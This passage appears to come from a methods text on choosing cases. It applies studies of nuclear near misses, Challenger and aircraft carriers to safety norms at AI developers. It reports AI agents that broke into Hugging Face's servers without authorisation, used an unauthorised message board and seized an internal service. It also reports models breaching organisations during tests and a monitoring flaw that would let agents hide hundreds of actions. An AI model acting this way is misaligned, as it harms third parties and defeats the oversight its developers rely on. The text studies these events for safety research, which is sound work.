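The political scientist Scott Sagan used this kind of reasoning to compare two schools of thought about accidents. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets trouble spread before anyone can intervene. The high reliability researchers, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, had studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with remarkably few disasters. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions associated with this research, including back-up channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a danger, recruits who will sustain a culture of safety, constant training, and learning from accidents and near misses.

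In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan chose the United States' nuclear weapons as his case. Few organisations seemed better placed to meet the high reliability researchers' conditions for safety. An accident could have started a nuclear war, so leaders had an overwhelming reason to care about safety. The armed forces had money for back-up systems and could select, train and discipline their personnel to a degree that a chemical company could not. No American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. This made it a most-likely case for the high reliability researchers' theory and a hard case for Perrow's. If the system had repeatedly come close to disaster, it would be hard to believe that ordinary companies could do better with fewer of these advantages.

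He searched formerly classified archives for close calls and found many. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, and it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

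In another example, a safety measure became a hazard. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Bombers on such flights watched the early-warning radar at Thule so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack on the radar from a loss of communications. Sagan pointed out that if the plane had crashed on the base, it might have destroyed both the radar and the back-up, and looked from a distance like the start of a war. He also found that misunderstanding, political manoeuvring and cover-ups had kept the military from learning much from such incidents.

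Sagan concluded that back-ups, discipline and learning by trial and error had not made the arsenal safe. But in his closing passage (reproduced in Milan 2016, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*), he wrote that the military had performed worse than people knew but still "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". He attributed the problems to the limits of organisations in general, not to incompetence among the people in charge.

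### The high reliability researchers reply

La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994). He denied that he and his colleagues had ever proposed a theory that good organisation prevents accidents. He said they had described how a few organisations performed so well, and had not claimed that the conditions they found were enough to guarantee safety elsewhere. He also did not accept that their work and Perrow's were rivals, since someone can think that serious accidents will happen eventually and still study what makes them rarer.

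Sagan's case counts against the claim that money, discipline and back-ups are sufficient for safety. If La Porte is right, nobody quite held that claim. La Porte could agree that these measures are insufficient and still think they make accidents less likely. Testing that would require knowing how many close calls the same weapons would have produced under a more careless organisation.

Gerring's complaint about loose theories applies here too, because neither school had said how many close calls to expect. Either school could cite the Volk Field incident, since a bear and faulty wiring brought the system within moments of sending up nuclear-armed planes, but an officer on the runway used his judgement to stop them. Decades without an accidental nuclear explosion are similarly ambiguous, since they probably reflect both skill and luck.

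Sagan's evidence is more persuasive about process than about outcomes. If organisations become reliable by learning from near misses, officials who hide them are a problem even when no disaster follows. The flights over Thule also show that a back-up meant to reduce danger can create it. Both findings are surprising because they come from an organisation that had strong reasons to get these things right. They are also claims about specific mechanisms, so La Porte's reply about the scope of his theory weakens them less. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) later went further in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, arguing that the high reliability researchers' conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

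### Anthropic as a most-likely case

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for a most-likely case among AI developers. It had the largest share of staff among the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, and thezvi, who is critical of all the companies, judges that it works hard at its safety culture. One might therefore think that if safety norms don't lead staff to stop dangerous work at Anthropic, they won't do so anywhere.

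Calling Anthropic an easy case is open to Rapport's challenge, though. thezvi also thinks that much of Anthropic's staff does not share the safety culture, in which case the supposed cause is weaker than it looks. And as a trillion-dollar public company, Anthropic is presumably under great pressure to keep releasing products. Like Aalborg, it may have both an unusually strong commitment and an unusually strong force opposing that commitment. A researcher would have to measure both before calling it an easy case.

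Two events from 2026 look like possible tests. On 24 February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, took effect. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. According to Semafor's headline, the reason was to avoid slowing development. The new condition makes sense only as a response to competition, since a company that pauses without a lead may leave the most advanced development to a less careful company.

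This policy decision is poor evidence about staff norms. Nobody has shown that employees knew of a particular danger in February and carried on regardless. An engineer with very strong safety norms could also support the change because she believes that one developer pausing alone would make the world more dangerous. Perhaps leaders would drop such a pledge with probability 0.4 if safety norms governed their staff's conduct and 0.5 if they did not. The change should then lower the probability that norms govern conduct from 0.5 to about 0.44.

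It bears much more directly on another claim, that a company founded on concern about safety will keep a burdensome promise when its competitors make none. Anthropic is close to a most-likely case for that claim, and it gave the promise up. By the inverse Sinatra inference, one should expect less of similar promises from other developers. A defender can reply that Anthropic kept its goal and changed only its view of how to reach it. This reply can at least be tested, because a company that drops unilateral pauses only because of competition should still pause when it has a clear lead and its safeguards are inadequate. If Anthropic is ever in that position and does not pause, the defence will be hard to sustain.

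Because the policy change has a known date, researchers could also compare how willing engineers were to halt risky work in January and in March.

The other event looks more like a success. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations (tests of its models' hacking abilities) and paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. But a month earlier it had disclosed a serious failure. Its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

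The August pause is an easy case, because almost any company would want to stop evaluations that had led its own models to break into other people's computers, if only to avoid being sued. Even if staff had brought the pause about entirely by themselves, that success would raise belief in the claim from 0.5 to no more than 0.58 on the figures in the table. The decision may instead have come from the company's leaders.

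A researcher could learn a lot more from the months between April and the disclosure at the end of July by finding out when the first employee realised that a model had reached a real organisation, and whom they told. If someone noticed in May and reported it the same day, this would be another unsurprising success. If several people noticed and kept quiet for weeks, it would be a failure in a most-likely case, and if they recognised the danger and the norms were widely shared, it would refute the universal version of the claim. If nobody noticed, the episode would provide evidence about Anthropic's monitoring but little about its norms, since people can't escalate a danger they don't know about.

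### Meta and the delayed Muse model

Meta seems like a least-likely case for stopping work on safety grounds. In August, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged the United States to lower barriers for open models, which anyone can download and modify. In September, he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, but he also mentioned that Meta had held back a model in its Muse series over concerns about safety and security, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

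But Li Settlement was a useful case because it had the cause Tsai was interested in. If people call Meta a least-likely case because they think its staff care little about safety, a delay there can't show what strong norms achieve, though it would threaten the claim that shared norms are necessary for a voluntary stop. If instead many of Meta's engineers do share such norms and the chief executive was reluctant to delay, the delay could be strong evidence that norms work even in a hostile setting. Which interpretation is right depends on what Meta's staff expect of each other, and outsiders know very little about that.

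The delay has several other possible explanations. Zuckerberg may have ordered it himself. The security concern may have been more about protecting the company, for example from thieves who wanted to copy the model, than about protecting the public. After the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, Meta's lawyers may have worried about liability if a Muse model did something similar. Or the model may have fallen short of Meta's expectations, and safety was a more flattering reason to give than quality. No public evidence supports any of these explanations, but none is far-fetched.

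Zuckerberg also had a reason to present the delay as a safety decision. If Meta holds back a risky model without being told to, he can argue that companies don't need a coordinated slowdown. His account may still be true, but he might well have emphasised safety whatever the actual mix of reasons. Suppose the chance of a delay explained publicly in this way is 0.3 if norms among Meta's staff can stop a launch and 0.25 if they can't. The announcement then raises the probability that the norms can stop a launch from 0.5 to only about 0.55. The ideal least-likely case in the table would have raised it to 0.89. Most of the difference comes from the rival explanations, which a well-chosen least-likely case is supposed to exclude.

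Meta's internal messages could narrow down the explanations for the delay. The norm explanation requires warnings from engineers dated before the decision, but those warnings alone wouldn't establish it. A manager's complaint that the team refused to ship would be much stronger evidence. Some of the evidence might become public. If Meta releases the model with new safeguards and much the same abilities, safety or security was probably a real reason for the delay, though it could still have been Zuckerberg's reason rather than his staff's. If Meta releases it with the old safeguards and much better test scores, the model probably wasn't ready earlier.

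## Extreme cases

A researcher can identify an extreme case, such as an unusually harmful accident, without any theory of what caused it. Seawright and Gerring measure how extreme case i is by its distance from the average, in standard deviations:

extremeness(i) = |xᵢ − x̄| / s.

Here xᵢ is the case's value, x̄ is the mean of all the cases and s is their standard deviation. On the democracy scale from −10 to +10, the mean in 1995 was 2.76 and the standard deviation was 6.92. Qatar and Saudi Arabia both scored −10, so their extremeness was 1.84, the highest of any country. Extremeness depends only on how rare a value is, so if most countries had been dictatorships, a democracy would have been the extreme case.

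The five invented developers in the section on deviant cases escalated 48.2 percent of warnings on average, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. E, at 75 percent, is the most extreme, about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, although it was within a point of the fixed prediction. D missed its prediction by 42 points but is only about 0.4 standard deviations below the mean. Its rate of 40 percent is ordinary for this group and is unusual only given how strong its safety norms are.

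In a small population of n cases, the score can't exceed (n − 1)/√n, which a case reaches when all the others are identical. This limit is 1.79 for five developers and 2.67 for nine, so a researcher who counted only cases more than three standard deviations from the mean as extreme would never find an extreme AI developer, however unusual one was. With so few companies, it makes more sense to rank them.

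### Exploring with ordinary cases in view

Seawright and Gerring call the extreme-case method "purely exploratory". A researcher starts with an unusual outcome and looks for possible causes, or with an unusual cause and looks for possible effects. Once she has a definite hypothesis, they advise her to switch to another method.

They restrict it because an extreme case is unrepresentative by definition. Suppose the researcher visits only E and finds that its founders came from aviation, that its safety committee meets weekly and that its engineers rarely work at weekends. She might think any of these explains why E's staff escalate so many warnings. But if A's safety committee also meets weekly, and A escalates only 25 percent of warnings, weekly meetings can't be enough. Seawright and Gerring call companies like A background cases. They think sample bias is unlikely to be a problem if the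 researcher keeps such cases in view as points of reference. She needn't study them in depth, since a single fact about each may rule out an explanation.

Their definition treats an extreme cause and an extreme outcome alike. In *The Case for Selecting Cases That Are Deviant or Extreme*, Seawright (2016) notes that scholars who favour deliberate selection have mostly recommended typical cases, deviant cases or cases with an extreme outcome. Seawright compared the selection rules using statistical models and simulations, and rejected much of this advice. For many kinds of discovery, the best cases were deviant ones and those with an extreme value on the suspected cause, while cases with an extreme outcome were much less useful.

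One reason to choose a case where the suspected cause is extreme is that a hidden factor related to that cause should be easiest to see there. Suppose strong safety norms tend to go with generous funding, with a correlation of 0.5. If the relationship is linear, a company two standard deviations above the mean on norms will on average be one standard deviation above the mean on funding, which a visiting researcher might well notice. At a company with average norms, funding will probably be average too, and the researcher would have no reason to consider it. An extreme outcome is harder to interpret, because it could come from any of its causes or from a measurement error.

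Among the invented developers, A and D are the most extreme on norm strength, with scores of about 1.3 and 1.1, and E and A are the most extreme on escalation, with about 1.4 and 1.2. A researcher with time for two visits who followed Seawright's later advice would choose by norm strength. She would visit A and D, and could find out that project managers at D were blocking warnings. If she chose by the outcome, escalation, she would visit E and A instead. With other numbers, choosing by outcome could have worked better, so this is only an illustration.

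But a researcher must already know something about a cause to choose a case by it. Outsiders rarely know how strong an organisation's safety norms are, but they do hear about its disasters. Many famous studies of safety therefore began with an extreme outcome.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. It was the 25th shuttle flight and the first NASA lost. If a loss counts as 1 and a safe return as 0, that flight's extremeness among the 25 is 4.8, the maximum possible for that number of cases.

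The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets had failed. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. A presidential commission then found that NASA had been flying with O-ring damage for years. NASA's managers seemed to have broken their own rules to keep to the schedule.

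The sociologist Diane Vaughan was comparing cases of misconduct by organisations and wanted one that wasn't a profit-seeking company. She chose the Challenger disaster, which "appeared to be a typical case of misconduct," she says in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She started from her earlier theory that competition and scarcity push organisations to break rules, their structure gives them opportunities to do so, and regulators fail to deter them.

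Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how she tested it. The commission had made NASA hand over its records on the boosters, and the National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of them. She also had about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators, and nearly 60 percent of the interviewees had never testified before the commission. She obtained the engineers' risk assessments for every shuttle launch, and interviewed engineers and managers herself, some of them many times.

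Vaughan picked the three most controversial of the alleged rule violations. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that these actions had followed NASA's rules, so she threw out her hypothesis and started again. The commission had misread other actions in the same way. For example, after serious O-ring damage in 1985, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager waived it before every remaining flight until Challenger. Commission members thought he had ignored it. But at NASA a launch constraint meant that an item needed an extra review before launch, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after that review.

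Vaughan corrected several of the commission's errors by doing what Seawright and Gerring recommend, comparing the extreme case with ordinary ones. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to see the words "acceptable risk" in the booster assessment charts and accused NASA of playing Russian roulette. The commission had collected such charts only for the boosters. When Vaughan looked at charts for other parts of the shuttle, she found the same words, because NASA's procedure required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable. Similarly, an engineer's warning of "catastrophe" used the official name of a category that covered more than 700 parts. The commission had also called as witnesses the seven working engineers who opposed the launch, but none of the eight others who took part in the discussion that night.

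Her new explanation was the normalisation of deviance, a process in which people gradually come to accept as normal something that departs from their original standard. She reconstructed it launch by launch:

1. Engineers found unexpected O-ring damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger.
2. They analysed it, sometimes made a repair, and concluded that the risk was acceptable.
3. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm their analysis.
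4. When damage appeared again, the earlier decision served as a precedent.

Managers and engineers made these decisions together. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the assessments that justified earlier flights. Vaughan attributed the agreement partly to shared professional training, which taught both groups to expect compromises between safety, cost and schedule.

She explained why nobody stopped the process with the term "structural secrecy". Everyone involved knew about the damage, but the way NASA divided and summarised information hid how serious it was. In the formal review before each flight, engineers at the lowest level might argue for a whole day over thick packs of charts, but by the top level the matter took up two pages and ten minutes.

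When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, they corrected minor facts, but almost nobody objected to her interpretation. This supports her interpretation less than it seems to, because her account cleared them of deliberate wrongdoing. The one objection came from Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had argued hardest against the launch. He said, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because if NASA's culture determined what people thought, it is hard to explain why he and several colleagues resisted the night before the launch. Vaughan's theory is better at explaining why years of damage hadn't already stopped the flights.

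NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of foam hit its wing during launch. According to Columbia Magazine, the board that investigated the accident reached conclusions similar to Vaughan's. This suggests that the pattern was not limited to the O-rings. But Vaughan had worked with the board, so its conclusions were not independent of hers.

The Challenger case suggests that staff may follow shared safety norms faithfully while their view of what counts as dangerous slowly changes. The universal version of the claim, that staff always stop or escalate work they recognise as dangerous, would still be true because they would no longer recognise the danger, so it would give outsiders little reassurance.

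### Unusual successes

Researchers can also choose cases from the other extreme, organisations with surprisingly few accidents. In the 1980s the high reliability researchers La Porte, Rochlin and Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, observed air traffic controllers and the crews of American aircraft carriers at work. Roberts suggested asking how often an organisation could have failed catastrophically and didn't. If the answer was tens of thousands of times, she considered the organisation highly reliable.

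Aircraft carriers were a good puzzle because crews land jets on a short, moving deck, sometimes at night, and many of the sailors are barely out of school and soon leave for another post. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported that even the lowest-ranked person on deck had the authority, and the duty, to suspend flight operations if they saw a danger. Superiors might review the decision later, but they didn't punish sailors for being wrong and often praised them publicly for being right. When traffic became heavy, colleagues would gather around a busy controller's screen to look for anything he had missed, and supervisors would offer advice rather than orders.

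The Berkeley researchers had no comparable set of accident-prone carriers, so it is difficult to know whether the sailors' authority to stop flights made the carriers safe or was just something the researchers noticed there. The Navy's past would be a useful background case, since flying from carriers was far more dangerous in the early 1950s. But the Navy later introduced angled flight decks and standard procedures, so the improvement may be due as much to equipment and written rules as to norms.

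After the Challenger disaster, one engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but added, in a transcript that Vaughan quotes, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything." On a carrier, a teenager of the lowest rank could have stopped a launch. This contrast suggests that safety depends on whether people of any rank can halt work. The hypothesis is plausible and directly relevant to AI developers, but these two cases can't test it because they differ in too many other ways. A carrier crew may land dozens of planes in a day and learn from each landing, whereas NASA had flown the shuttle only 24 times in almost five years.

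### From three disasters to AI developers

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's concept to AI developers, and believe they are the first to do so at length. They draw lessons from Challenger, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They say they chose these cases "for their records", because investigators had documented the failures exceptionally well. They accept that the cases show how organisations drift towards disaster, but not how often drifting organisations have one.

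Four mechanisms connect the cases. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof to people who want to delay, who must show that going ahead is dangerous. False assurance from past success leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. Challenger illustrates both. The third mechanism is structural secrecy. At Three Mile Island, operators had dealt with years of minor faults through informal workarounds, without systematically reporting or analysing them. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees carried out much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which was responsible for checking it.

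The Boeing case may not belong with the others. In Vaughan's account, people sincerely believe that they are acting safely. But Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks", that its safety processes identified concerns, and that the company's culture overrode them under commercial pressure. This sounds more like the misconduct that Vaughan expected to find at NASA and didn't. An AI developer whose staff knowingly take a risk needs a different remedy from one whose staff can no longer see it.

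Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are already at work in AI development. They say companies compete intensely, treat each trouble-free release as evidence that the next will be safe, and write and enforce the policies that limit their own conduct. These claims are fairly convincing. The evidence for structural secrecy is thinner, because much of it comes from safety researchers who resigned and publicly complained that products came first. If leaders heard a researcher's warning and rejected it, the problem was their priorities rather than structural secrecy.

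The word "deviance" is also hard to apply to AI developers. NASA engineers had an original standard for the O-rings, so Vaughan could show how far they moved from it. AI developers have no mature standard, and Barkett and colleagues point out that practices that would otherwise look deviant can become the standard. One remedy is to compare a company with its own past, for example by asking whether a test result that delayed a launch in 2024 would still delay one today.

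Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their argument. Full evidence of normalisation exists only after the failure, and a company learning under difficult conditions would also be expected to have resignations and revise its safety policies. They therefore propose a partial test: revisions to safety policies should follow new safety information if developers are learning, but should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive over time if developers are normalising deviance.

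Checking whether policy revisions followed competitors' moves or safety incidents is a good idea, because successive versions of many policies are public and a researcher can date each change. But timing alone will rarely show what prompted a revision. Suppose competitors make important moves at random, once every two weeks on average. The chance that at least one falls in the 30 days before a given revision is 1 − e^(−30/14), or about 88 percent, even if the revision had nothing to do with competition. Safety incidents have also become frequent, so many revisions will follow both a competitor's move and an incident.

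If a company tightens its policy after incidents and loosens it after competitors' launches, it is probably both learning and yielding to competition, and the researcher could use the direction of the changes to estimate how much it does of each. She should decide which events count before reading the revisions. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to pause only if it had a significant lead looks like evidence of normalisation, since the new condition refers to competitors. But it is a single revision, and the company made it openly and on purpose, whereas NASA's engineers did not notice how far they had moved.

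### Staff decisions before the Hugging Face attack

Barkett and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence of what AI models can do, but it is also a rare chance to see how staff at a developer responded to warnings. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. The attack is therefore extreme mainly in its scale and in how the agents worked together.

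The technical report gives this sequence of warnings and decisions.

| Date | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
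| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and made repairs. |
| 7 July | Staff restarted the hacking tests. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, which had just disclosed a break-in, whether it had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–21 July | After another alert, staff stopped the tests, linked them to the break-in, and told Hugging Face and then the public. |

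The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so staff had perhaps three opportunities to prevent it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But hindsight also misled the Challenger commission, which picked out the warnings that turned out to matter and overlooked the routine in which they occurred.

To avoid the same mistake, a researcher would need to see how on-call staff dealt with other alerts. Suppose they handled 40 alerts from hacking tests in the first half of 2026, including the one on 27 June, and stopped the test only twice. Letting a test continue would then be normal, and the decision's extremeness score would be about 0.2. If they stopped the test 38 times out of 40, the score would be about 4.3, and the researcher should find out what was different on 27 June. No such figures are public. It is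 quite plausible that staff usually let tests continue, because people who run hacking tests must expect suspicious activity and could hardly stop for all of it.

The evidence for structural secrecy is better. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though one team had seen an agent using it in late May and responders had come across it again on 27 June.

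It is less clear that OpenAI's staff had normalised anything. NASA's engineers repeatedly accepted O-ring damage over several years, while OpenAI's account covers about six weeks and only a few decisions. OpenAI's staff did resemble NASA's in one respect, since they repaired the specific fault they had found and then carried on, but competent engineers learning from a mistake might do the same. The restart on 7 July, two days after the alert, could reflect production pressure or justified confidence in the repairs, and OpenAI doesn't mention any deadline.

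The incident also doesn't refute the universal version of the claim about safety norms. The team that noticed the agents in late May may have thought them harmless. It may have reported them to someone who didn't pass the report on. Or its members may have recognised a danger and kept quiet, which would be a counterexample if staff widely shared safety norms. OpenAI's account is consistent with all three possibilities. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company's report for containing no reasoning by its employees, and without that reasoning nobody can tell which possibility is correct.

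OpenAI did not ask outside investigators to examine the sighting in May or the decision of 27 June. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail, and that it voluntarily admitted two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, for six days. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, and they concentrated on how the agents behaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since argued that independent investigators need to be able to interview staff.

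Vaughan could study NASA so closely because a commission with legal powers had forced the agency to produce its records. OpenAI may yet have to produce its own. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company over the attack and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. If investigators publish what they obtain, a researcher should read the messages of staff who saw no problem as carefully as those of staff who did.

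The Hugging Face incident may suggest to a researcher that developers miss dangers because early sightings don't reach the people who handle incidents. She could test that idea on the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models. If early sightings there reached the right people promptly and the break-ins still happened, poor communication can't be the whole explanation.

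## Getting access to confidential companies

A researcher could use the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models to test whether early warnings reach the right people, but only if someone at those companies shows her the internal messages. If OpenAI is the only developer that will talk to her, she will probably study OpenAI, even if another developer better fits the rules for choosing cases.

*Cases of Convenience?* (2017), by the political scientists Kendra Koivu and Annika Hinze, describes a gap between what methods textbooks advise and what researchers do. Practical matters, such as which languages a researcher speaks and which places she already knows, often shape her choice of case, and she then gives a methodological reason for it in the published study. Among AI developers, the convenient case is OpenAI. By the end of November 2026 it had published a detailed account of the Hugging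 Face attack, admitted several groups of outside evaluators, dismissed three researchers who then spoke to the press, and been sued by the state of California. Outsiders have far less material on Mistral or Alibaba, so they could easily develop a theory from OpenAI alone and present it as applying to AI developers in general.

### Entering a closed organisation, or living next to it

Sociologists have gained access to organizations more secretive than AI developers. Torin Monahan and Jill Fisher wrote *Strategies for Obtaining Access to Secretive or Guarded Organizations* (2015) after he had studied the intelligence-sharing centres that US authorities created after the September 2001 attacks and she had studied the companies that run clinical trials for the drug industry. They encourage researchers to persist and try several ways in, since one person's refusal may not bind others who can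 grant access. They also treat negotiations over access as data. For example, if a developer's press office refuses an interview request within an hour but a team lead agrees to an interview at a conference, the researcher has learned something about who controls information at the company.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had no security clearance, so he could not observe the secret work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where physicists designed nuclear weapons. Instead, in the late 1980s he moved to the town of Livermore, where he lived among the laboratory's employees, joined in local social life, and interviewed both weapons scientists and the protesters who opposed them. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996) he argued that secrecy was part of how the scientists saw themselves, and that taking part in nuclear tests initiated young designers into the community as full members.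 He later called his approach "polymorphous engagement", meeting people in many places and collecting whatever kinds of evidence each place offers.

Gusterson's approach can provide good evidence about safety norms but almost none about the behavior they are supposed to cause. Norms consist largely of what people expect of their colleagues, and a researcher can learn about those expectations outside the workplace. If she spent a year among engineers in San Francisco, she could learn whether they would think badly of someone who restarted a suspicious test. But she couldn't find out how often anyone restarted one, because she wouldn't have access to the company's logs.

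The closest published work on AI is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argued that these activities hold together a community with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members work at technology companies, universities and policy organisations. No developer controls access to this community, although people choose what to post and organisers choose whom to invite. Studying it doesn't show what members do at work, and it misses employees who never join. The study also describes an earlier period. OpenAI alone has grown more than tenfold since late 2023, and many of the newcomers may never have read the forums.

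### Current and former staff

When a press office arranges an interview, the company controls who speaks and perhaps who sits in the room. An employee contacted privately decides what to reveal but takes a risk. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026, over what it called mishandled information, has probably made that risk seem larger. Private interviewees also tend to refer the researcher to friends. An engineer who worries about safety will probably suggest colleagues who share the worry, so the researcher may never meet the team that finds the subject tiresome.

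Former staff can speak more freely, but until 2024 OpenAI restricted them severely. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that contained similar provisions and carried his signature.

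OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company unless the promise was mutual. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop enforcing such agreements, let staff raise concerns anonymously, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

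Because of these agreements, a researcher can infer very little from the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024. Suppose 90 percent of former staff with serious complaints kept quiet because they had signed, and 99 percent of the rest kept quiet because they had nothing to report. If a researcher initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that a particular person had a serious complaint, that person's silence would lower the estimate only to about 48 percent. Silence since then should be slightly stronger evidence that a person had no complaint, but former employees must still keep the company's secrets, and many own shares that would lose value in a scandal.

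### What whistleblower law protects

Developers' own rules matter because staff read them before they talk to anyone. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy. Other companies may have had good policies, but a researcher could not read them to find out what an employee might risk by giving an interview.

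California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most heavily trained models from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The Act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

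The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects more people, covering contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can protect someone who goes public, but usually only if earlier reports brought no proper response, the danger is imminent, or a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

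Neither law helps a sociologist much. California's SB 53 protects an engineer who tells the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but not one who tells a visiting researcher. A confidential interview doesn't fit neatly into the European routes either, because it is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public. Both laws also concern danger or lawbreaking, whereas a researcher who studies norms mostly wants to hear about ordinary working life, such as who asked for a delay last month and whether anyone minded. An employee who describes that may breach her contract without exposing anything that a whistleblower law covers. The researcher will often have to offer anonymity instead, and readers then can't check who her sources were.

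### Incident reports

A developer that publishes an incident report decides which period it covers and how much detail to include. OpenAI confined the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack to a single week of events. Even complete access to a developer's messages is of limited use to investigators who don't have time to read them, and these investigators were short of time. Mother Jones reports that they spent six days on site, but that OpenAI had at first invited them for only two. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

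SB 53 should produce more incident reports, but few that outsiders can read. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The Act exempts these reports from the state's public-records law, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, beginning in 2027. The definition mostly covers events that have harmed someone, though it also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. If an engineer notices a problem and stops a test in time, the company will usually have nothing to report, so the state's files will contain few events in which safety norms worked.

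### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for a time under agreed terms of access. Unlike Gusterson, she might see both what staff expect of each other and what they do.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI gave them internal code, documents and access to some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and had to use the company's devices. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could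 not independently disclose what it had removed.

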